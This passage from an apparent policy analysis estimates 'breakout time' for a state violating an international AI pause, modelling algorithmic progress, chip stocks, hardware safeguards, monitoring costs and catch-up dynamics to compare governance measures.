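Researchers measure progress in algorithms by how many times less computation it takes to train an equally capable model a year later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts this yearly factor at roughly 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 6 and a range of 1 to 50. Epoch AI's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a much higher figure because it tracks the model that reaches each level of ability with the least computation. The estimates differ so much partly because developers often don't publish their training compute, and partly because benchmarks soon become too easy to compare models over several years.

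The table applies these rates to a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. The last column ignores memory limits and assumes 40% utilisation of 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered. The lowest factor is Rahman's assumption for a world where that agreement restricts research.

| Yearly factor | FLOP needed after three years | Time until the run fits under a limit of 10^24 FLOP | Time until 16 H100s could finish it in a year |
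|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 × 10^25 | 11 years | 15 years |
| 3 | 4 × 10^24 | 4.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 6 | 5 × 10^23 | 2.6 years | 3.5 years |
| 10 | 10^23 | 2 years | 2.7 years |
| 60 | 5 × 10^20 | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |

The number of chips a violator needs to train a forbidden model falls long before the model becomes legal to train. A state that unlocks 500 chips a day needs 108 days to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed for an equally capable model falls by a factor of 3 each year, the state would need 62 days a year later and 36 days two years later. To keep the delay at 108 days, the safeguard would have to become three times as hard to defeat every year.

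A limit on FLOP might itself slow this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the paper's experiments, it cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If progress depends on ever larger runs, it will slow when runs stop growing.

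The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. As Epoch AI points out, the paper extrapolates from small experiments to runs about 100,000 times larger. Epoch also thinks that much recent progress came from better training data, which a limit on FLOP would restrain less. Relying on a factor of 1.5 in an agreement would therefore be a large risk.

### More chips, and chips without safeguards

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, so it doubles every nine months. It grew faster in 2023, by about sixfold.

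Once the safeguards are broken across the whole fleet, a larger stock of chips directly shortens a training run. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's data centre at Horinger will grow from 81,000 H100-equivalents to 141,000 by early 2028, which would cut the time for a run of 10^26 FLOP from 36 days to 21.

If the state has to unlock chips one by one, more powerful chips shorten the delay, but extra chips in storage don't. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips in 2026 with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s, or almost four H100s per chip. If one of these chips takes as much work to unlock as an H100, a run that would take 108 days with H100s would take 55 with the newer chips. Two years of algorithmic progress at a factor of 3 per year would reduce that to 18 days.

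Chips made outside an agreement need no unlocking. Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. If China kept a tenth of that output out of an agreement, it could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in 33 days.

Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch expects that if Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. That would leave China far behind in a race to build the most capable AI, but breakout time depends on the number of chips, not China's share. One percent of Nvidia's 2026 output is 230,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete the same run in 13 days. An agreement could also require safeguards on Huawei's chips, but the Chinese state would know their weaknesses better than any inspector.

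### A more advanced start

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The UK government's AI institute found a gap of four to seven months in cyber skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Users can also remove the built-in restrictions on open-weight models.

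If an agreement stopped the leading companies from advancing but let others keep publishing models up to the same level of capability, open models could catch up with the frontier within months. A state that had never trained a leading model could then start its breakout from an open model that was just as capable.

A good starting model can greatly reduce the computation needed to train its successor. In distillation, developers train a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's abilities with about 3% of the original's training compute. DistilBERT was a small language model from 2019, and the reduction may be smaller for a state that wants its new model to surpass the original.

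### The agreement clock

Gan has worked out how quickly the time to respond disappears during a pause. The model puts capability on a scale from 0 (AI that automates machine-learning engineering) to 1 (AI that surpasses human scientists in every field). The follower's monthly progress is:

a · e^(γt) · 10^(F_B) + δ · (F − F_B)

F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's. The first term is the follower's own research, which starts at speed a and accelerates as computing capacity grows (at the rate γ) and as the follower's models improve. The second term is what the follower learns from the leader, which closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month. This learning slows as the gap narrows, so the follower has to close the last part mostly through its own research.

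Gan takes the 18 months from 0 to 1, the follower's six-month lag and its 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Computing capacity doubles every six months, so research speed, which grows with its square root, doubles every year. Fitting the equation to these inputs gives a δ of 10.6% a month and implies that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from learning. The 12-month catch-up time is therefore an assumption, and the model's result is how fast that time falls.

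During a pause that both countries respect, the gap between them stays the same while their data centres keep growing. A follower that starts cheating later has more computing capacity, so it catches up in less time. It needs 8.61 months to catch up if it starts after one year of compliance, and 5.74 months if it starts after two.

The leader keeps its lead if it restarts before then. Gan's condition is:

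the shorter of (detection time + restart time) and (time left in the pause) < catch-up time

The left-hand side is the leader's exposure, the time it stays paused while the follower advances. The time left in the pause limits this exposure because the leader will restart on the agreed date even if it has noticed nothing.

A fixed standard for the speed of response fails this test. Suppose the parties agree at the start that detecting a violation and restarting within a year is fast enough. The follower cheats in month 12 of a 24-month pause, and the leader finds out ten months later. By then the follower has been ahead for more than a month, even though the leader has met the standard.

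The equations also give the slowest response that is safe throughout a pause of a given length. The last row uses the length of Plan A's pause and assumes that the pause begins at the same capability level as in Gan's example.

| Length of pause | Slowest safe response |
|---|---|
| Under 12 months | Any, because the leader restarts in time anyway |
| 24 months | 7.4 months |
| 36 months | 4.2 months |
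| 60 months | 1.2 months |

Faster detection takes more monitoring. In Gan's game, the monitoring needed to deter cheating roughly doubles over two years. Catch-up time falls below 6.89 months in month 18.9, and from then on the monitoring costs more than either country gains by cooperating instead of racing. After two years, cooperation would be worth 0.70 to each country, net of monitoring costs, compared with 1.0 for racing.

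Catch-up time differs from breakout time because a state could finish a forbidden run and still be behind, or could use better algorithms to catch up without a forbidden run. Catch-up time also applies only to a country that is behind, although a leader can break out too.

Gan's model has no hardware safeguards, so the secret programme runs at full speed from its first day. If the follower starts cheating after two years but first spends three months defeating a safeguard, Gan's equations imply that it would catch up after 8.1 months instead of 5.74. The safeguard gives the leader only 2.4 more months to respond, because the follower's data centres keep growing while its engineers work on the chips.

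### How much the clock depends on its assumptions

The assumed growth in computing capacity, a doubling every six months or fourfold a year, is too fast. Epoch AI found that capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026. The table compares Gan's results with two alternatives. In the first, capacity doubles every nine months, and the model is refitted to the same 12-month catch-up time. In the second, a cap stops all growth when the pause begins.

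| Growth in computing capacity | Catch-up time at the start | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months (Gan) | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
| Doubles every 9 months | 12.0 months | 9.6 months | 7.4 months |
| None | 15.1 months | 15.1 months | 15.1 months |

At the slower rate, cooperation stays worthwhile until about month 27 instead of month 18.9. With no growth, catch-up time doesn't fall at all.

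The assumption about the follower errs in the other direction and is too optimistic. The model is fitted so that the follower's own research is as fast as 1.7% of the leader's computing capacity would allow. By Epoch AI's sales figures, China has about 14% of America's computing capacity, which would make its own research about 37% as fast as the leader's, compared with 13% in the model. Gan tests followers whose own research is 27% and 42% as fast as the leader's, still starting six months behind. At the start of the pause, they would need 9.1 and 7.6 months respectively to catch up, and cooperation stops being worthwhile in months 8.0 and 2.5. National shares are a crude guide, because most chips in both countries do other work. Still, this correction matters more than the one for chip growth and shortens the life of an agreement between the United States and China.

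The leader's speed has little effect on how long cooperation can last. If the leader needed 36 months instead of 18 to go from 0 to 1, the last date for cooperation would move only from month 18.9 to 19.1. The split of the prize has a larger effect. If the leader would get 55% of the prize in a race instead of 50%, the follower would gain less from cooperating and be more tempted to cheat, and cooperation would last only until month 10.8.

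The model includes better algorithms that a secret programme finds for itself, but it also leaves out those that other researchers discover during the pause. If those researchers keep publishing, catch-up time will fall faster than the model predicts. The exact dates are unreliable for all these reasons, but catch-up time falls in every version of the model in which computing capacity keeps growing.

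### How governments could lose control of chips

Past a certain point, governments might be unable to restrain AI through chips at all. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes 15 developments that could lead to this and judges how reversible each would be.

Three of the reasons concern hardware. Governments might lose track of existing chips, lose track of new production, or stop trusting the devices that monitor chips. Barnett considers the first two difficult to reverse. Most computing capacity is still in a few large data centres, but smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading chips elsewhere. States that expect a ban might also stockpile chips in advance, or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Production is easier to track and should stay concentrated in a few factories for some time, because new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature.

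Barnett thinks trust in monitoring can be restored if it is lost. Governments could let inspectors see everything that runs on their chips or, as a last resort, switch the chips off while inspectors watch. But switching the chips off would end the ordinary AI services that hardware safeguards are meant to protect.

Barnett thinks progress in algorithms is almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a method. If this progress continued until a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, controlling chips would no longer work. Distributed training could weaken these controls sooner, by letting a violator combine many small clusters that are each legal.

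Training a dangerous model would be just as hard to undo. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it, so once a dangerous model had been trained, governments would have to monitor small clusters everywhere, including those that never train anything.

Nobody knows where any of these points of no return lies, so Barnett recommends acting early. The first steps would be to track chips, keep the supply chain concentrated and develop monitoring devices, none of which requires a halt. These steps cost little compared with a pause, so they are reasonable even for a government that doubts it will ever want one. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and a pause might be possible with fewer of these conditions in place.

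### Lower limits and caps on chips

Governments can respond to better algorithms most directly by lowering the FLOP limit. If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, they have to divide the limit by three each year to keep the permitted models equally capable. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would fall to about 4 × 10^22 after three years, close to the 10^22 below which the draft by Scher and colleagues leaves training unrestricted.

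Each cut would outlaw training runs that had been legal the year before and bring more universities and small companies under inspection. It would not slow a state that had already decided to ignore the limit. But it would keep law-abiding developers farther from dangerous capability, so a violator would have less to start from.

Governments would probably resist negotiating a new cut every year, and one that planned to cheat could refuse. They might more readily sign a schedule of cuts at the start, with each cut taking effect unless all parties agreed to cancel it. But a schedule based on a yearly factor of 3 would soon be far too loose if the true factor were 10.

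A cap on chip stocks would preserve catch-up time better, since the follower in Gan's example would need 15.1 months to catch up at any point in the pause. The cap would have to count H100-equivalents rather than chips, or owners could replace old chips with much more powerful ones. Its main drawback is that ordinary AI services would have to share a fixed amount of computing capacity while demand for them grew.

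The United States and China would also want different caps. A freeze at present levels would leave China with about a seventh of America's capacity, which China would be unlikely to accept. Equal caps would be fairer, but a follower with the leader's computing power catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so detection would have to be much faster from the first day. The United States would probably refuse equal caps, because it would have to switch off or give up most of its chips.

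### Restricting research and withdrawing models

Barnett expects that any halt lasting more than a few months would need some restrictions on AI research. Inspectors could track leading researchers and interview them regularly. Few people can advance frontier AI, so others might notice if a government recruited them into a secret programme. But states might not open classified laboratories to inspectors, and inspectors would learn little from interviews once AI systems did the research.

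A limit on FLOP would make these restrictions easier to enforce if the most valuable algorithms work best in large runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that researchers have to test such an algorithm at many sizes to learn how much it helps. A state that could run only small tests wouldn't know which of its ideas would work in a breakout. The restrictions would also take away researchers' freedom to publish, and medicine and other fields would lose useful methods along with the dangerous ones.

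Secrecy also helps preserve the delay. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader raises catch-up time at the start from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises it only to 13.3. The benefit of secrecy counts against Plan A's proposal that companies publish their algorithms, although openness also makes cheating easier to detect.

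Withdrawing existing models would achieve little, because inspectors can't confirm that every copy is gone. The largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on one ordinary disk. Barnett adds that training a large model leaves copies on many chips, as well as saved versions from earlier stages. Governments could more easily stop new releases, but this would harm everyone who builds on open models. Chinese companies might object most, since the open model ranked highest for cyber skills in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* comes from a Chinese company, Z.ai.

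### Responding faster or stopping sooner

If governments can't keep catch-up time from falling, they can require faster detection each year. A 36-month pause could begin with a response time of just under 12 months and shorten it to about four months by the end. Cheaper monitoring would make this affordable. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation worthwhile through month 31.8, but if the cost doubles, neither country would sign. Inspected states would have to accept more frequent visits just as their AI became more valuable, so they should agree at the start to the later, tighter standard.

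Gan also suggests making the pause more valuable by having both countries commit to the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it. Cooperation would then carry less risk of catastrophe, so each country would be willing to pay for more monitoring. In the example, this extends cooperation from month 18.9 to month 25.5, as long as checking the research raises the cost of monitoring by no more than 27%. Both governments have a reason to accept because neither gives up any capability, but some safety research would reveal how their most advanced models work.

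A scheduled restart is the simplest remedy and probably the easiest to agree to, because each government knows when it can resume. In Gan's model, a pause of less than a year would be safe even if nobody detected anything. But a pause that short leaves less time for safety research. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 27% after a 12-month pause, 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36. These figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the chance after a 24-month pause is 79%.

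Both countries would also prepare for the restart date, much as critics of the Iran deal feared Iran would prepare for the end of its limits. They could shorten the pause and renew it only if detection had kept up with the fall in catch-up time. In a 24-month pause, they would review it after a year and restart unless inspectors could show they would detect a violation in time for the leader to restart within seven months.

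## Putting a value on a breakable safeguard

Governments deciding where to spend money and political effort can compare stronger safeguards, more inspectors, fewer chips and a faster response by how many months each adds to breakout time. The time a laboratory needs to defeat a safeguard is a poor guide to its value. A safeguard that takes a year to defeat might lengthen breakout time by a year, by a week or not at all, depending on what else the state has to do and what other chips it has.

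### Added delay

The first thing to calculate is how much longer a breakout takes because of the safeguard:

added delay = breakout time with the safeguard − breakout time without it

Suppose a state has 100,000 H100s and wants to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. Without safeguards, the run takes 29 days. If the state has to unlock its chips one by one, at 500 a day, it needs 108 days, so the safeguard adds 79 days.

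The safeguard adds less delay if the state has other work to do anyway. Suppose the state also needs four months to prepare a data centre. Without safeguards, it would finish the run after 149 days. With them, it could unlock 60,000 chips while the builders worked, keep unlocking more during the run, and finish only about 12 days later.

A seal that only shows tampering adds no delay to an open breakout. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider such seals sufficient for checking what chips have already done. A binding promise about what chips will do requires an enclosure that permanently disables the chip when someone breaks in.

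### The quickest route

A state doesn't have to use chips that have safeguards. It might have older chips, make its own, buy smuggled ones or rent capacity abroad. Breakout time is how long the quickest route takes, so once one of these is quicker than breaking the safeguard, strengthening the safeguard further doesn't lengthen breakout time.

The table compares four routes to a run of 10^26 FLOP. The first three times come from the formulas in earlier sections, assuming 40% utilisation and smuggled chips as fast as an H100. The number of smuggled chips is an estimate for China in 2024 from the CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group.

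| Route | Chips | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking safeguarded chips | 500 more each day | 108 days |
| Domestic chips kept out of the agreement | 88,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of Huawei's output in 2026 | 33 days |
| Chips smuggled in one year | 140,000 | 21 days |
| Small unregistered clusters | About 75,000 H100s in 4,706 clusters | Up to 2 years |

Smuggled chips are scattered among many owners, so a government would need time to collect them. Estimates of their number vary. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) gives a figure of tens of thousands a year. But even 30,000 would finish the run in 97 days, sooner than the government could by unlocking safeguarded chips. CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. If each were a tenth as fast as an H100, together they would finish the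 run in 15 days.

Older chips without safeguards will remain a quick route to a forbidden run for years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in safeguards would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace those without them in frontier development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Even then, a chip too old for the frontier could be used for a smaller forbidden run.

Nearly all unguarded chips must be removed before the safeguard determines breakout time. A state with 27,000 unguarded H100s, equal to 1.4% of China's stock of about 2 million H100-equivalents, could finish the run in 108 days without unlocking anything. If it also unlocked 500 guarded chips a day, it would finish in 67 days. Because a state can combine the two routes, the time for the quickest single route is only an upper limit on breakout time.

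The importance of the small clusters depends on the size of the forbidden training run. Rahman modelled a developer who links clusters of at most 16 H100-equivalents over ordinary internet connections and has two years to train. The hardware would cost $1.6 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. Because small clusters have too little memory for a model of the ideal size, Rahman estimates that the largest run would produce a model only as good as one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a normal data centre.

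The 34 clusters that perform 10^25 FLOP in two years would reach 10^24 FLOP in about ten weeks. If their chips have no safeguards, no safeguard in large data centres can raise breakout time for a 10^24 FLOP run above that, at least against a state with $31 million to spend.

Renting is different because the owner can cut off the customer. A state that secretly rented 20,000 H100s would need 146 days, and the owner would have to stay unaware of the purpose for all of that time. The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants a coalition of countries to control access to cloud computing as well as chips and chip factories, so that countries outside the agreement can't supply what its members have given up.

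Some routes are also easier to detect. Suppose other countries need two months to respond. Unlocking declared chips takes the state four months, and inspectors notice after half a month, which leaves other countries a month and a half to spare. Building a hidden cluster takes six months, but nobody notices for five, so they act a month too late. A state that wants to finish before anyone stops it will choose the slower, hidden route. Governments should therefore calculate the time to spare on every route and spend their next dollar on the route with the least.

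Existing proposals don't do this. *How to Catch a GPU* compared eight of them and found that they focus more on controlling monitored chips than on finding hidden ones, although the paper predicts that finding hidden chips will become impossible first.

### Odds instead of averages

A breakout happens once, so a safeguard that holds for a very long time in one case doesn't make up for one that fails immediately in another. Governments should ask how likely breakout time is to exceed the time they need to detect a breakout and respond.

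In this invented example, other countries need six months to respond. Safeguard A always holds for eight months. Safeguard B has a 60% chance of holding for 24 months and a 40% chance of holding for only one, because the state may already have a way to break it on all its chips. To keep the arithmetic simple, these times include the training run.

| | Average breakout time | Chance that it exceeds six months |
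|---|---|---|
| Safeguard A | 8 months | 100% |
| Safeguard B | 14.8 months | 60% |
| A, if the state also has an unguarded route of 5 months | 5 months | 0% |
| B, if the state also has an unguarded route of 5 months | 3.4 months | 0% |

B's average is almost twice A's, but B fails in two cases out of five. Once the state has a five-month route that avoids the safeguards, both fail every time, and money spent improving either is wasted until someone closes that route.

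The ranking depends on how much time the others need. If they needed nine months, A would always fail and B would still work 60% of the time. If they are unsure whether they need six months or nine, A is better if the chance of needing only six is above 60%.

Using both safeguards is better than using only one, provided they are on the same chip. The state then has to defeat both, so it needs at least eight months, and 24 if B holds. If half the chips have A and the other half have B, the state can attack whichever half is easier. It has a 40% chance of getting through in one month and otherwise needs eight, so the combination is no more likely than B alone to hold for six months. This assumes that half the chips are enough for the run.

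B is also less of a deterrent than one might expect from its 60%, because that figure reflects other countries' uncertainty about whether the state has a method of breaking it. The state itself knows. If it has no method, it will probably not try, and if it has one, it can expect to succeed. B would then prevent most breakouts by discouraging states without a method, but it would not stop any breakout that was attempted. The 60% therefore can't be compared directly with the 32% chance of timely detection that is enough to deter a government from cheating in Gan's main example, even though it is nearly twice as high.

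### Other ways to buy delay

Governments could slow training without changing the chips by limiting how fast groups of chips exchange data. Training needs far more communication than answering users' questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a group of 128 H100s running Llama 3.1-405B, which has to send about 131 gigabytes per second to train the model but only about 85 kilobytes per second to answer questions in text.

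Newer training methods might reduce the bandwidth that training needs 10,000-fold, to 13 megabytes per second. The paper therefore suggests a cap of 125 kilobytes per second, which would still make training roughly 100 times slower. Loading the model at that speed would take 75 days, so inspectors would have to allow faster transfers, perhaps every two days.

A 29-day run that became 100 times slower would take about eight years. But the cap has this effect only while it is in place, and the paper acknowledges that a state leaving the agreement could remove it very easily by changing the network equipment. In an open breakout, the cap might therefore add only days or weeks.

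Even a secret violator might find a way around the safeguard. Clymer points out in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* that reinforcement learning consists largely of a model attempting tasks, which requires little communication. A state could use its declared chips for the attempts and a hidden 5% of its computing power to update the model. Sending a 3-gigabyte model back to the declared chips over a 100-kilobyte-per-second connection would take about eight hours, which is slow but probably fast enough.

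Clymer suggests three stricter measures, any one of which would probably delay training by at least a year:

- proving that declared work accounts for more than 95% of the chips' computation or memory
- erasing the chips' memory every few minutes
- recalculating a sample of outputs precisely enough that less than 0.01% of traffic could hide forbidden data, compared with about 1% in current prototypes

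Clymer's estimate assumes that AI isn't rapidly inventing better training methods. It also applies only to a state that is still pretending to comply, because a state that has expelled the inspectors can switch these checks off.

Powering chips down while rival inspectors watch is the most reliable way to show that nobody is using them. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. The operator can also restore it from that point, so this measure adds little delay. Its main benefit is that inspectors would detect a restart almost immediately.

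The table compares these measures for an open breakout by a state that needs 29 days to train on 100,000 chips.

| Measure | Breakout time for 10^26 FLOP | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard that needs a chip-by-chip break | 108 days | A few percent of data-centre costs, and years to introduce |
| Safeguard with a fleet-wide break already prepared | 29 days | The same |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | 29 days plus refitting the network | Small for text services, more for other uses |
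| Chips powered down | 29 days plus restarting | All services those chips provide |
| Scrapping all but 27,000 chips | 108 days | 73% of the chips |

For a state with 2 million H100s, a safeguard that limits it to unlocking 500 chips a day gives the same breakout time as scrapping almost 99% of its chips, and the chips can stay in use. This is the strongest case for hardware safeguards, but it holds only if the state cannot unlock all its chips at once and has no quicker route to breakout.

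Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% normally, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% with high-level support. At $30,000 each, 2 million H100s cost $60 billion, so 5% would be $3 billion. If the chips last four years, leaving them off would waste about $15 billion a year, not counting the lost services. However, governments could switch chips off or slow their connections within months. An agreement made soon would have to start with these measures and rely on a fast response while chips with safeguards gradually replaced the others.

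Tighter chip limits can also make up for a more capable starting model. *AI breakout time*, the September 2026 proposal for a pause with years to spare, suggests that allowing GPT-6 and a certain number of chips might give the same breakout time as allowing only the weaker Fable 5.0 and twice as many. This is an illustration that the proposal doesn't calculate. Governments can count chips but can't confirm that a state has deleted a model, so limiting chips is safer than limiting models.

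None of these measures is enough on its own over many years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that on-chip safeguards would also struggle against years of open resistance, because a state could build its own chips without them.

### Objections to the measure

Breakout time can look much more precise than it is. Even for Iran, where inspectors counted the centrifuges, estimates in June 2020 ranged from three to six months, according to the Arms Control Association. Nobody has measured how fast a state could unlock AI chips. If it could unlock between 50 and 5,000 a day, a run of 10^26 FLOP could take from 34 to 342 days. Governments should publish that range and plan for the shortest time in it.

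Governments could also narrow their estimate of breakout time by experiment. The United States reportedly kept centrifuges of the same model as Iran's to test its assumptions about their output. Governments could give safeguarded chips to their own laboratories and time how long the laboratories take to unlock a thousand. The result would still be only an upper limit on breakout time, since another state might have a faster method.

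A bigger problem is that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of a fleet-wide break. The 40% in the example could as easily be 10% or 90%, and even if an experiment finds no flaw, a rival may have found one. This uncertainty most affects safeguards that depend on firmware, and it is a good reason to prefer designs that force an attacker to work on every chip.

Governments without a precise estimate of how much a safeguard raises the chance of stopping a breakout can still decide whether to buy it, by calculating the smallest increase that would justify its cost. Suppose a safeguard costs $3 billion, stopping a breakout in time is worth $1 trillion, and there is a 10% chance that the state will attempt one. The safeguard is then worth buying if it raises the chance of stopping the attempt by at least three percentage points, so even a mediocre one is a good purchase. If stopping the breakout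 is worth only $100 billion, the safeguard has to raise the chance by at least 30 points.

That calculation assumes nothing else changes, but a safeguard may encourage governments to take other risks. Scher and colleagues expect chip safeguards to permit wider use of the chips with fewer inspections. If fewer inspections delayed detection by three months, the other countries in the example would need nine months instead of six, and safeguard A would no longer be enough.

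Exports carry the same danger. Suppose a government would sell advanced chips to a rival only with safeguards, and the rival would need 36 months to get enough chips another way. If the government sells them with safeguard B, breakout time falls to 24 months, or to one month if the rival has a fleet-wide break. The added delay is then negative, even though the safeguard works as its designers intended. False confidence is therefore the most serious objection, and better estimates alone won't remove it. Governments would also have to keep the inspections and export limits they would want if the safeguard failed.

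Critics of the Iran estimates pointed out that breakout time measures what a state can do, not what it intends. A safeguard can also provide some evidence of intent, because a state can hardly explain a thousand opened chips as an accident, as it could unusual power use or a missing report.

Suppose again that one state in 1,000 is cheating, and that an inspection of a cheating state has a 63% chance of finding an altered chip. If inspectors wrongly report tampering in only one honest case in 10,000, a single finding makes it 86% likely that the state is cheating. In the earlier example, where the test had a 1% false-alarm rate, one alarm made cheating 8% likely. Stronger evidence would help other countries agree on a response, even if the state finished its run first.

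A safeguard can also be useful without stopping a determined state. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that a safeguard should be compared with having no hardware controls at all, and that it needs only to make evasion meaningfully more expensive and complicated. The argument is convincing for companies and small states, many of which couldn't afford to ruin thousands of chips while learning to unlock them. If the safeguard stops them, intelligence agencies have fewer suspects to watch. The argument is much less convincing for a great power, which could afford the losses.

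Longer breakout times could also reduce the monitoring an agreement needs while everyone complies. In Gan's game, deterring a follower that can catch up in 4.4 months takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring one that needs 12 months. If the same inverse proportion holds, a safeguard that lengthened the time available from six months to eight would reduce the monitoring needed by a quarter.
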